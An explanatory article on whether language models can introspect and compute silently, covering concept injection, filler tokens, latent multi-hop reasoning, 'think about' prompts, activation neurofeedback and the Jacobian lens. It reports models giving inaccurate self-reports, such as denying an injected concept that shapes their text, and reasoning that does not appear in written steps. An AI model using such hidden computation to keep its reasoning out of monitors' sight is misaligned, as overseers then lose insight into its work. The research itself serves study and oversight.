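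Comșa and Shanahan's example of a success concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks among likely tokens. They set it low for an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and asked the model to estimate whether it was high or low. The model answered that its recent responses had been consistent and focused, so the temperature was relatively low. When asked the same question at a high temperature, it answered that it had no such setting. In the successful case, the temperature affected the text and the text affected the report. Comșa and Shanahan consider that causal link enough for a minimal form of introspection.

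Anyone with a copy of the conversation could estimate the temperature in the same way. This method can't help with a silent task, which by design leaves no trace in the text. A report on silent work is informative only if the model's internal state influences it without going through anything the model has written.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey sets requirements for counting a model's report about its internal state as introspection. The report must be accurate, it would have to change if the state changed, and the state must influence it internally. The model must also have registered the fact about its own state before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love." Lindsey wouldn't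 count that as introspection if the model chose "love" simply because the word now had the highest score.

### Telling models about a concept that researchers put there

Self-reports are usually hard to check because nobody knows the model's true internal state. Lindsey got around this by creating the state himself. To get a concept vector for a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector to its residual stream and asked whether it detected anything. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The last requirement rules out responses in which the model inferred the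 injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model, and at the best strength. Without an injection, none of the publicly released models that Lindsey tested claimed to detect one in 100 trials. (Zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.)

Lindsey tested whether adding any vector makes the model more likely to answer yes. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it didn't answer yes any more often. He also tested whether the vector just makes the model more likely to talk about dust, with the claim to detect an injected thought being a way to bring it up. When he changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, the success rate was 18 percent in 50 trials, about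 the same as before.

These controls are good evidence that some reports depend on internal states, but they support only the model's claim to have detected a concept and its name for that concept. Opus 4.1 also wrote that the thoughts felt artificially placed or like a whisper, and the experiment didn't test these descriptions. The result also depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

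In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind such reports in open-weight models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found a two-stage circuit. In the layers soon after the injection, components called evidence carriers respond to unusual changes in the residual stream, and different concepts activate different carriers. Active carriers suppress other components, called gates, which otherwise push the model towards its default answer, "No". The model is then more likely to say that it detects something.

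Naming the concept depends on components in later layers that are largely separate from those used to detect it. Naming is less surprising than detection, since adding a "bread" vector late in a model naturally makes it more likely to write "bread". Detection requires the model to respond to a mismatch between its internal state and the rest of the context.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model say yes. They took concepts that Gemma usually detected (66 percent on average) and swapped in the values of poorly detected concepts along the single direction that best separated the two groups on average. Detection fell to 39 percent. When they left that direction alone and swapped everything else, it fell to 44 percent. That direction accounts for part of the effect, but the rest of the vector carries a similar amount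 of the signal.

The ability comes from training after the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The base version of Gemma, which has had only that initial training, claimed to detect an injection in about 40 percent of trials whether or not there was one. The researchers also tested versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved at successive stages of training. Training on example responses didn't enable OLMo to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one, but training on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response did. The pairs taught it to say no when there was no injection, and it still sometimes said yes when there was one.

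### Why a denial is weak evidence

A denial from Opus 4.1 is weak evidence that nothing was injected, because the model misses four injections out of five. If the chance of an injection is 50 percent to begin with, a denial lowers it only to about 44 percent. A successful report raises it to at least 87 percent, even on the pessimistic assumption of 3 percent false alarms.

In some of these misses, the concept clearly affects the text. With the vector for "ocean" added, Opus 4.1 falsely denied detecting an injected thought and wrote that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

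Part of the reason seems to be that training teaches models to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that underlies refusals. At a fairly low injection strength, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. The unmodified model evidently had much more information about the injection than its answers revealed.

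Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found this kind of disagreement inside a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected concepts while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation and later asked about them. By default, the model answered that nothing had happened. But when the researchers converted activations from its intermediate layers into word scores, they found clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. When they added to the prompt a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate at which the model reported injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

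These results don't make "yes, I worked it out" good evidence that a model did a silent sum. The injection results are informative because the models almost never claim to detect an injection when there is none. Nobody has shown that models so rarely claim silent sums they didn't do, and the number game gives reason to expect such false claims, since a model that plays along with an instruction will readily say that it followed it. Researchers would have to measure how often models say yes when the sum is absent from their activations. The injections also put a foreign pattern into the model, and noticing that may have little in common with keeping track of the model's ordinary work.

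A model can give a false report of internal processing that did take place. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was apparently wrong, but the model did add 36 and 59. Opus 4.1 denied that a concept was present while that concept was shaping its sentence. Similarly, a model that says it didn't calculate 3² − 2 while copying, or describes a method it didn't use, may still have done the calculation.

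## How well models answer when they may not write out the steps

A model's account of its own silent work is weak evidence, but anyone can check its answers to problems. If the problems take several steps and the model has to answer at once, a high score means that it did those steps, or something equivalent, without writing them out. Researchers can run this test on commercial models whose activations they can't record, because it uses only the model's text. The test shows fairly easily that unwritten computation happens, but it is harder to test whether an instruction to calculate silently adds anything.

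### Several steps with nothing written

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on multiplying two four-digit numbers and on evaluating nested expressions with five to seven operations on numbers from −99 to 99. A shorter expression of the same form is ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2, which equals 6 because 15 mod 7, the remainder when 15 is divided by 7, is 1. The researchers showed each model ten solved examples and told it to reply with just the number.

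Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that received the painting prompt, got 31.5 percent of the nested expressions and 61.0 percent of the multiplications right. Guessing would score close to zero on the multiplications. Memory is an unlikely explanation too, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and the researchers drew 1,000 problems at random. (A product of seven or eight digits usually takes more than one token to write, so the multiplication task gives the model a few forward passes rather than a single one.)

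3² − 2 is far easier than any of these problems, so a correct "7" after the copying would not be evidence that the model had calculated it earlier.

These scores measure how well a model answers without written steps only if it wrote none, and models often write steps even when told not to. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Inertia* that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode switched off, still wrote out some inference in 99.9 percent of its replies to open-ended questions. For the five models whose reasoning mode they could fully disable, strictly demanding only the answer raised the share of bare answers on such questions from near zero to roughly 40 percent. Mean accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, presumably because the visible steps had been helping.

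Discarding replies that contain written reasoning biases the score upward, because models tend to write out steps on harder problems, which leaves the easier ones. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to count before answering a nested expression, it reasoned in writing in about 60 percent of replies and scored 67.4 percent on the rest. They then wrote the count and the word "Answer:" into the model's reply, so the model only had to produce the number. Written reasoning almost disappeared, and accuracy was 57.0 percent. Some companies don't let users start the model's reply this way, so the scores for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 may be too high.

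### Questions that combine facts

Researchers also use two-hop questions, which require a model to look up one fact to find another. For example, to give the final letter of the capital of Haryana, a state in India, the model must first identify the capital as Chandigarh, which gives "h". Memorized answers are a more serious worry here than in arithmetic. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because her name and the country often appear together in its training text, without working out the year. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

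*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter control. The researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so no earlier text could have connected them. Without writing out the steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, though they could combine an invented fact with a real one. So models can combine facts without writing out the steps, but knowing each fact is not always enough.

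In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) added random numbers to numerical facts so that a model was unlikely to have memorised the answers. One question was "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" The model may well have memorised that Mozart died at 35, but hardly any text will connect him with 128. The researchers first removed facts that the model couldn't reliably recall when asked for them alone. Without writing any steps, DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, then correctly answered 54 percent of these questions and 21 percent of questions that asked for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers.

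Another of their tasks needs no outside facts. The prompt defines a few variables with nonsense names, such as bec = 50 and cad = 2·bec − 21, and some irrelevant ones, then asks for 2·cad − 29. The model has to find 100, then 79, then 158, then 129. DeepSeek V3 got 31 percent of these problems right. Since the names and numbers are random, it must have calculated those answers from the prompt.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested commercial models on questions that chain real facts together. According to Brauer and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro answered 18 percent of his three-hop questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. His work is better known for testing how meaningless text placed between the question and the answer affects performance.

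### Dots in place of reasoning

Filler text, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100, is the same for every question, so it carries no information about the problem. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a model can still learn to use it.

Their main task, 3SUM, gives the model a list of numbers, each a short row of digits, and asks whether any three of them add up to zero when only the last digit of each column's total counts:

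$$\exists\, i,j,k \text{ distinct}: \quad x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv 0 \pmod{10} \ \text{ in every column}.$$

For 15, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10, and so do their second digits.

Finding three numbers that sum to zero is difficult in one step because attention compares positions in pairs. Pfau and colleagues describe how dots could help. At each dot, the model adds one pair of numbers. In the next layer, it checks at each dot whether a third number brings that pair's total to zero. Finally, at the answer position, it checks whether there was a match at any dot. A longer list needs more dots but not more layers, because the pairs don't depend on one another.

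In general, extra positions can help because they let the model do more work in parallel. The number of layers still limits how many steps it can do one after another, as He and colleagues proved for filler text.

The researchers trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters, tiny by current standards, from scratch on 10 million examples. On lists of 12 numbers, it reached 100 percent accuracy when it wrote dots before answering. A version trained to answer immediately reached 66 percent, which is close to guessing.

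The model needed particular training to learn to use the dots. In half the training examples, the researchers replaced the dots with a written list of all the pairwise sums, which can be computed in parallel. When they trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 numbers stayed at about 71 percent, no better than without dots. When the written examples instead used steps that each depended on the last, the model almost never learned to benefit from dots.

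In a second task, the filler was a repeat of the input. The model had to count pairs of numbers that add up to zero, but the researchers had shifted the digits, and only the last token of the input specified the shift. Accuracy was 78.7 percent with an immediate answer, 93.6 percent with the repeated input and 95.1 percent with written steps. The repetition helps because the model can't use later tokens when it processes a position, so it can't decode the numbers until they appear again after the shift. Ordinary questions have some of the same structure, since their first words usually come before the part that specifies what to do with them.

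Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which two commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler tokens than without them. They doubted that adding whole numbers would be a rich enough task for filler to help large models.

### Recent models gain without special training

That expectation was wrong. Greenblatt found in 2025 that recent Claude and Gemini models do better when given filler or when the problem is repeated, although nobody had trained them specifically for it. Brauer and colleagues report that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on Greenblatt's three-hop questions from 18 to 34 percent.

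In their own experiments, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54 to about 72 percent on questions like the one about Mozart, and from 31 to 61 percent on the equations with nonsense names. On sums of two atomic numbers, its accuracy rose by only three percentage points. Kimi K2, another open-weight model, improved from 27 to 36 percent on the same sums.

Baherwani and colleagues gave their 13 models a count from 1 to 100 before the answer. These are the percentages correct for six of them:

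| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | Nested arithmetic, with filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

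Opus 4.6 had the largest gain among the 13, from 61.7 to 91.7 percent on nested arithmetic, but that gain is probably the least trustworthy. When asked to produce the filler, the model wrote out reasoning in about 90 percent of its replies. The researchers had to discard those replies, which probably left mostly easy problems.

Filler doesn't allow longer chains of dependent steps, but DeepSeek V3 still gained from it on the equations, where each value depends on the one before. That chain has only four steps, which fit comfortably into the model's 61 layers. Brauer and colleagues looked inside the model and found the intermediate values in the same order of depth with dots as without, but spread over more positions. The dots seem to help by giving the model more positions for the same short calculation.

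In both studies, filler placed before the question gave little or no benefit. This is expected if the gain comes from computation on the question at the filler positions, because positions before the question have no access to it. In at least one case, though, the gain can't have come from such computation. With no solved examples in the prompt, adding a count as filler raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication score from 57.3 to 60.9 percent. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, the score was still 60.7 percent. They suggest that the extra tokens may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or that the shift in position mattered. In DeepSeek V3, changing what the model had stored at the filler positions changed its answers, so the explanation may differ between models.

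### What the instruction would have to add

The painting prompt resembles a filler experiment, with the copied sentence in place of the dots, except that the prompt also tells the model to work on the sum while it copies. Filler can help even when the model writes it itself. Kimi K2.5, a later model in the Kimi series, scored 28.7 percent on the equations without filler, 39.2 percent after writing 25 dots and 45.8 percent after counting to 25, on the attempts where it kept to the format.

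To find out what the instruction contributes, an experimenter could give a model the same problem and the same sentence to copy, with and without "work this out in your head while you copy", and then ask for the answer. Write $A(F,I)$ for the accuracy with both the copied text and the instruction, and put 0 for whichever is missing. The gain from the text alone is $A(F,0) - A(0,0)$, and the gain from the instruction is $A(F,I) - A(F,0)$. An instruction to calculate might also help when there is nothing to copy, perhaps by making the model less likely to break the answer format. Subtracting that effect leaves what the instruction adds during the copying:

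$$D = \big[A(F,I) - A(F,0)\big] - \big[A(0,I) - A(0,0)\big].$$

The instruction is extra text, so if it follows the problem, it works as filler even if its meaning has no effect on the model. The prompts without the instruction therefore need a sentence of the same length in the same place. The copied sentence must also be identical in both sets of prompts, because the content of filler can affect accuracy unpredictably. With a list of animal names as filler, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6 percent to almost zero because the model stopped using the short answer format. The problems should be ones that the model gets right about half the time, such as nested arithmetic rather than 3² − 2 for Sonnet 4.5.

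No published study seems to have run this comparison. The closest is a small check by Baherwani and colleagues, who gave Opus 4.5 the word "pause" repeated as filler. They tested it with and without the hint about the filler that they normally included in the system prompt, the text that sets up the conversation. On multiplication, accuracy was 71.8 percent with no filler, 80.7 percent with filler and the hint, and 80.8 percent with filler but no hint. On nested arithmetic, the figures were 45.8, 52.5 and 51.7 percent, in the same order.

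Nearly all of the gain therefore appeared without the hint. With 1,000 problems, chance alone could produce a difference of three or four points (somewhat less here, because both conditions used the same problems), so the hint might have had a small effect that the check missed. A hint about filler also differs from an instruction to calculate.

The prompts that Brauer and colleagues used are further evidence that filler can help without an instruction to calculate silently. The prompts told the models to answer immediately with "no reasoning, just the number", and accuracy on the equations still roughly doubled with filler. "No reasoning" presumably meant no written reasoning, but the prompts didn't ask for silent work either. The problem and the request for an answer were enough to start the computation, which makes it triggered computation. A gain from copying a sentence would have the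 same explanation unless the gain was larger with the instruction than without it.

Instructions can affect computation that a model doesn't write out when its output depends on that computation. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to multiply two four-digit numbers but to write "N/A" if the product was odd. The model had to check this before writing any digit of the product. It correctly wrote "N/A" for 33.5 percent of the odd products without filler and 44.5 percent with it, and it was as accurate as usual on the other problems. This check is easy, since a product is odd only when both numbers end in an odd digit. On two harder conditions, such as a remainder of 2 after division by 3, the model succeeded at most 10 percent of the time, and filler made no significant difference.

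The instruction clearly influenced what the model did here, but the model may work out the last digit of a product anyway, and the instruction may only have given that digit a new use. In the painting prompt, by contrast, the copied sentence is the same whether or not the model does the sum. The "N/A" result is therefore no reason to expect a model to calculate when its output doesn't depend on the answer.

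If someone ran the full comparison and found that $D$ was zero, the model might still have computed something while copying, because doing the same work with and without the instruction would also give a difference of zero. GPT-5.5 already gets nearly all of these problems right, so extra work could hardly raise its score. On problems that are too hard, a model could complete some of the steps and still answer wrongly. Brauer and colleagues found this with the atomic numbers. When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong sum, they could often still read from its activations both of the numbers it was supposed to add, but hardly ever the total.

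## Recordings from models told to think about a word

Researchers can record a model's activations while it follows the instruction, which lets them check for silent computation without relying on its answers or self-reports. Lindsey, who also ran the experiments in which models sometimes detected an injected concept, did the simplest experiment of this kind, without arithmetic. He told models to think about a word while they copied an unrelated sentence, then measured how strongly their activations represented that word.

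### Measuring "aquariums" in a sentence about something else

The prompt tells the model to write a given sentence and nothing else, and to think about, for example, aquariums while it writes. The comparison prompt is the same except that it says "Don't think about aquariums". Lindsey drew the sentences from a list of 50 and the words from another list of 50, including dust, poetry and volcanoes. He tested nine publicly released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, and unreleased variants of them that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals.

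Lindsey reused the concept vectors from the injection experiments, which come from requests such as "Tell me about aquariums". He recorded the activation at the last token before the reply and subtracted the average for 100 other words, such as desks, honey and justice. With $a(w)$ for the activation that the request about word $w$ produces at a given layer,

$$v_w = a(w) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b} a(b),$$

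where $b$ runs over the 100 other words. The subtraction removes what all these requests have in common, such as being requests for information, and leaves what is particular to aquariums.

Next, he recorded the activation $h_t$ at each token of the sentence as the model wrote it, and calculated its cosine similarity with the concept vector:

$$\cos(h_t, v_w) = \frac{h_t\cdot v_w}{\lVert h_t\rVert\,\lVert v_w\rVert}.$$

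The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. He averaged over the tokens of the sentence to compare models and layers.

A similarity of, say, 0.05 means little without a baseline. To get one, Lindsey made concept vectors for another 100 words, such as islands, pepper and zeppelins, and calculated how similar the same activations were to those. If the score for "aquariums" is higher than this baseline, the activations match "aquariums" better than an arbitrary other word.

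The instruction contains "aquariums" but none of the baseline words. A score above baseline therefore requires only that "aquariums" left some trace at later tokens, which priming would also produce.

The concept vector may also capture more than the topic. Lindsey recorded it when the model was about to talk about aquariums, so it may partly represent being ready to talk about them. He acknowledges that his vectors may carry meanings he didn't intend and that it is hard to determine exactly what a vector represents in a model.

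### More under "think" than under "don't think"

When Opus 4.1 was told to think about aquariums, its activations about two thirds of the way through the layers represented "aquariums" strongly. When it was told not to, the activations' similarity to the representation of "aquariums" was much lower but still slightly above zero. In 16 randomly chosen examples, the similarity often spiked at particular tokens, and Lindsey saw no obvious pattern in which ones.

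All the models represented the word above baseline when told to think about it, and more strongly than when told not to. Most still represented it above baseline when told not to think about it, much as people who try not to think of a white bear still report thinking of one. The gap between the two conditions typically appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the final layers.

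Both prompts contain the word, so its presence alone can't explain the gap, which is the evidence that the instruction matters. But the gap doesn't reveal which of the two instructions is responsible. Write $s_{+}$ for the average similarity under "think", $s_{-}$ for "don't think" and $s_{m}$ for a prompt that only mentions the word. Then

$$s_{+} - s_{-} = (s_{+} - s_{m}) + (s_{m} - s_{-}).$$

The first bracket is how much an instruction to think about a word adds compared with only mentioning it, and the second is how much an instruction not to think about it takes away. If the first were zero, models could suppress a word on request but would do nothing extra when told to think about it. Lindsey's two main prompts don't measure $s_{m}$, but Gurnee and colleagues later estimated it with prompts that only mention the concept.

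Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, ran the same copying task on 25 open-weight models and added a baseline prompt with no instruction and no mention of the word. "Think about" raised the concept's level well above this baseline. In most models, "Do not think about" left it near the baseline, even though the prompt contained the word. In these models, then, the high level under "think about" can't be an automatic effect of having the word in the context. Either a word in the prompt has little effect on the concept's level at later tokens, or the negative instruction cancels that effect.

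This may not conflict with the above-baseline scores that Lindsey found under "don't think", because the two baselines are different. Lindsey compared "aquariums" with other words under the same prompt, while Kowalski and colleagues compared one word under different prompts. They also measured the size of the activation's component along the concept vector instead of the cosine. The models themselves may also differ.

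They also found that the concept was, on average, strongest at punctuation and at words such as "the". They suggest that the activation at a content word has to encode a lot for the model to copy the sentence correctly, while the activation at a comma or an article has room for other information.

A different way of reading activations gave a similar result in one example. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, studied models that produce both text and images. They took the activation at a text token, put it into a request for a picture in place of the word "thing", and had the same model generate the picture. They told a model called Show-o2 to think about a bicycle while copying an unrelated sentence. The activation at the word "the" in the copy then produced a picture of a bicycle in all three attempts. It never did so when the prompt told the model to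 think about something else. This method needs no concept vector, so it avoids the question of what such a vector means. It doesn't rule out priming, because the prompt about something else had no reason to contain the word "bicycle".

### Promises of reward and punishment

Lindsey also replaced the instruction with a condition, "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded", and compared it with a version ending in "punished". In Opus 4.1, the results were very similar to those for the direct instructions. He then tried positive and negative versions of sentences that didn't ask the model to think about anything.

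| Positive version | Negative version | Gap in Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Think about aquariums | Don't think about aquariums | Clear |
| If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded | … you will be punished | Similar |
| If you think about aquariums, I will be happy | … I will be sad | Similar |
| If you think about aquariums, I will donate to charity | … to terrorist organizations | Similar |
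| There is such a thing as aquariums | There is no such thing | Much weaker or absent |
| I often think about aquariums | I don't often think about them | Much weaker or absent |
| If *I* think about aquariums, you will be rewarded | … you will be punished | Much weaker or absent |

The last row is the most useful control. It has the same reward and punishment as the second row and nearly all the same words, but the user has to do the thinking instead of the model. If a pleasant word like "rewarded" were enough to strengthen any nearby concept, the two rows should have had similar gaps. Opus 4.1 apparently responds differently to a reason for it to think about aquariums than to a reason for someone else to do so, which is hard to explain as a reaction to individual words.

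These controls test only whether a positive version has more effect than a negative one. A sentence such as "I often think about aquariums" and its negative version could still both strengthen the model's representation of the concept considerably.

A promise of reward for thinking about aquariums is also an indirect request to think about them. A model that has learned to recognise indirect requests would treat the promise like a direct request, so its response to the incentive doesn't show that it wants a reward.

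### What happens in the last layers

The vector after the last layer determines which token the model writes next, so a concept still present there can affect the output. In the Claude 3 models, the oldest that Lindsey tested, the concept remained above baseline in the final layer. He compares this to a motor impulse, as if the model were partly preparing to say the word. In Opus 4.1 and other recent models, the concept's representation fell back to baseline by the final layer. Lindsey calls this representation "silent" because it has effectively no influence on the output.

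He suggests that more capable models may be more confident about the next token of the sentence they are copying, so that the representation of that token outweighs everything else. This could lower the cosine similarity without any active suppression. Suppose the activation has a component of size 2 along the aquariums vector and a total length of 10, which gives a similarity of 0.2. If later layers add a strong prediction of the next word that brings the total length to 40, the similarity drops to 0.05 even though the aquariums component hasn't changed. Standard transformers rescale the final vector before scoring the tokens, so a component that is small relative to the rest also has little influence on what the model writes.

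### An ability that every model has

Opus 4 and 4.1 were best at detecting an injected concept, which older models rarely did. But Lindsey found the basic "think about" effect in every model, and the gap between "think" and "don't think" was typically larger in the older and less capable ones. Among the 25 open-weight models, larger models didn't consistently show more control either. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the highest overall score.

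The effect probably comes from ordinary attention and instruction-following rather than advanced self-monitoring, because nearly every instruction-following transformer shows it and weaker models do it just as well as stronger ones. Lindsey similarly warns that this kind of control may not require introspective awareness. The comparison between Claude models is rough, though, because they differ in many ways besides capability.

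His proposed mechanism is correspondingly simple. Some attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) probably attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately. They would carry a little of "aquariums" to every later position whatever the instruction says, which would explain the traces under "don't think". To explain the gap, he suggests that the model also computes how worthy of attention a token or sentence is, and stores the result in the keys that attention uses to find information. In the notation of the attention formula, suppose the instruction adds a multiple $c$ of some direction $u$ to the key at position $i$. The new weight on that position, relative to any other position $j$, is then

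$$\frac{\alpha'_{t,i}}{\alpha'_{t,j}} = \frac{\alpha_{t,i}}{\alpha_{t,j}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{c\; q_t\cdot u}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

For heads whose queries line up with $u$, a positive $c$ increases how much the model retrieves from the position, and a negative $c$ decreases it. Lindsey suspects that models learned this mechanism to follow instructions to talk about a topic, and that "think about" uses it too.

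The reward prompts constrain this idea. The word "rewarded" or "punished" comes after "aquariums", so the activations and keys at "aquariums" are identical in the two versions. The difference must arise at "rewarded" or "punished", or later. The model could gather the concept again at one of those tokens and mark it there, or the queries at the copied tokens could differ. A mark on the word itself could work only for the direct instructions, where "think" or "don't think" comes before it.

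Nobody has yet tested this mechanism, and Lindsey acknowledges other limits of the experiment. He used only a few prompt templates, and the results may depend heavily on the wording. The effect might also be a by-product of preparing to write about the word. The instruction to write nothing else is meant to prevent this, but a model could still prepare to write about the word and then not do so.

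If the mechanism is right, the models look up the word more when they are told to think about it. The instruction would then be affecting internal processing by making the models hold a concept. But the prompt already contains the word "aquariums", so the model doesn't have to work anything out. The result is therefore little evidence about whether an instruction can make it do a sum.

### Asking models to change a score

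Another line of research adapts neurofeedback to language models, without telling them what to think about. In neurofeedback, people see a signal derived from their own brain activity, such as a circle that grows and shrinks, and learn to change it without being told how it works.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this for models in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They chose a direction in a model's activation space. For each sentence in a set about moral or immoral behaviour, they averaged the activations over the sentence's tokens, measured how far the average lay along the direction, and converted the result into a label of 0 or 1. The prompt contained up to 256 sentences with their labels, followed by an instruction to imitate one of the labels, but it didn't explain what the labels meant.

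In one version, the model wrote its own sentence. In the other, the researchers supplied a random sentence as the model's reply, so the model could meet the request only by processing the same kind of text differently. They measured success by how far apart the two instructions pushed the activations:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean when imitating 1} - \text{mean when imitating 0}}{\text{average standard deviation}}.$$

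The direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences was the easiest to shift. Ji-An and colleagues also tried principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them from sentence to sentence. Models could shift the first few components more than the later ones, most of which have no clear meaning. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can control only a small part of their activation space. Control improved with more examples and tended to be stronger in later layers and larger models. Kowalski and colleagues got a different result for model size, but they used different tasks.

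The control wasn't very precise. Examples labelled by an early component were usually worse at moving that component than examples labelled by other directions. This makes more sense if the examples suggest a kind of sentence, which moves many directions at once, than if the model locates the requested direction and adjusts it.

When the sentences were supplied, the pattern was similar but the effects were much smaller, and close to zero in early layers. Most of the success in the first version therefore came from the words the model chose.

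Lindsey and Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, raise the same objection to what remains. If the sentences labelled 1 are about helping people, a model told to imitate label 1 will prepare to write something kind. When the researchers substitute their own sentence, the activations may still reflect that preparation. In that case, the model has picked up a theme from the text, which requires no access to its own activations.

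This is a serious problem for the claim that models monitor and control their own activations. It matters less for the claim that an instruction can change what a model represents while the text stays the same, because a leftover plan to write something kind would itself be such a change.

To remove the clue, Aoki and colleagues had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and showed them only a score from 0 to 100 after each turn. The score came from a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property such as positive sentiment in the models' activations. The researchers told the models to maximise the score but not what it measured. Positive sentiment raised the score in one condition and lowered it in another, and in a third the scores were random. A model that could really control its activations would shift them in opposite directions in the first two conditions.

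For sentiment in the middle layer, the probe's output instead rose over the session in all three conditions, including the one with random scores. The researchers compared the first two conditions at the last turn in 120 tests, spread over four models, three properties and five layers. Half the tests used the probe, and half used the model's own judgement of the sentence. The difference was significant and in the right direction in 45 tests, too many to put down to chance, but 24 of those were for sentiment, and every effect was small, with $d$ below 0.5. The researchers note that failure at this task doesn't prove that the ability is absent.

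*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could control their activations on a fixed sentence. It found no control in seven models, and shifts of at most two points on a 100-point scale in the other three.

These weak results don't contradict the clear effect of telling a model to "think about aquariums". To raise an unexplained score, a model would have to find by trial and error which internal change increases it, without being able to vary its text. Lindsey's prompt names the target, so extra attention to that word is enough to produce the effect.

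## Recordings from models told to calculate while copying a sentence

Doing a sum silently requires more of a model than thinking about aquariums on request, because the prompt contains the word "aquariums" but not the answer to the sum. Gurnee and colleagues gave models such sums during a copying task like Lindsey's. Lindsey had to choose a word in advance and build a concept vector for it, whereas Gurnee and colleagues read the activations with the Jacobian lens, which scores every token in the model's vocabulary at once. An answer such as "nine" can therefore turn up even if nobody thought to look for it.

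### From an activation to a list of words

Suppose a researcher makes a tiny change $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The change passes up through the remaining layers and, through attention, across to later positions. It slightly alters the final-layer vector at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. If the change is small enough, the effect is proportional to it:

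$$\text{change in } h_{\text{final},t'} \;\approx\; \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\;\delta.$$

The fraction is a matrix called a Jacobian. It lists how much each number in the final vector changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues calculated it for a thousand passages of 128 tokens, similar to the text that models learn from, and took the average over passages, starting positions and all positions from there on:

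$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average matrix and then treat the result as if it had come out of the last layer. They rescale it and multiply it by $W_U$, the fixed matrix that turns a final vector into a score for each token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

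The tokens with the highest scores are the words that such an activation, on average over many contexts, makes the model more likely to say. (For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stop the calculation one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes adds noise.)

The J-lens averages over later positions as well as the current one, which makes it suitable for silent tasks. At "ook", the model is about to write "edly", but the lens can still detect "seven" there if similar activations tend to make a model write "seven" later.

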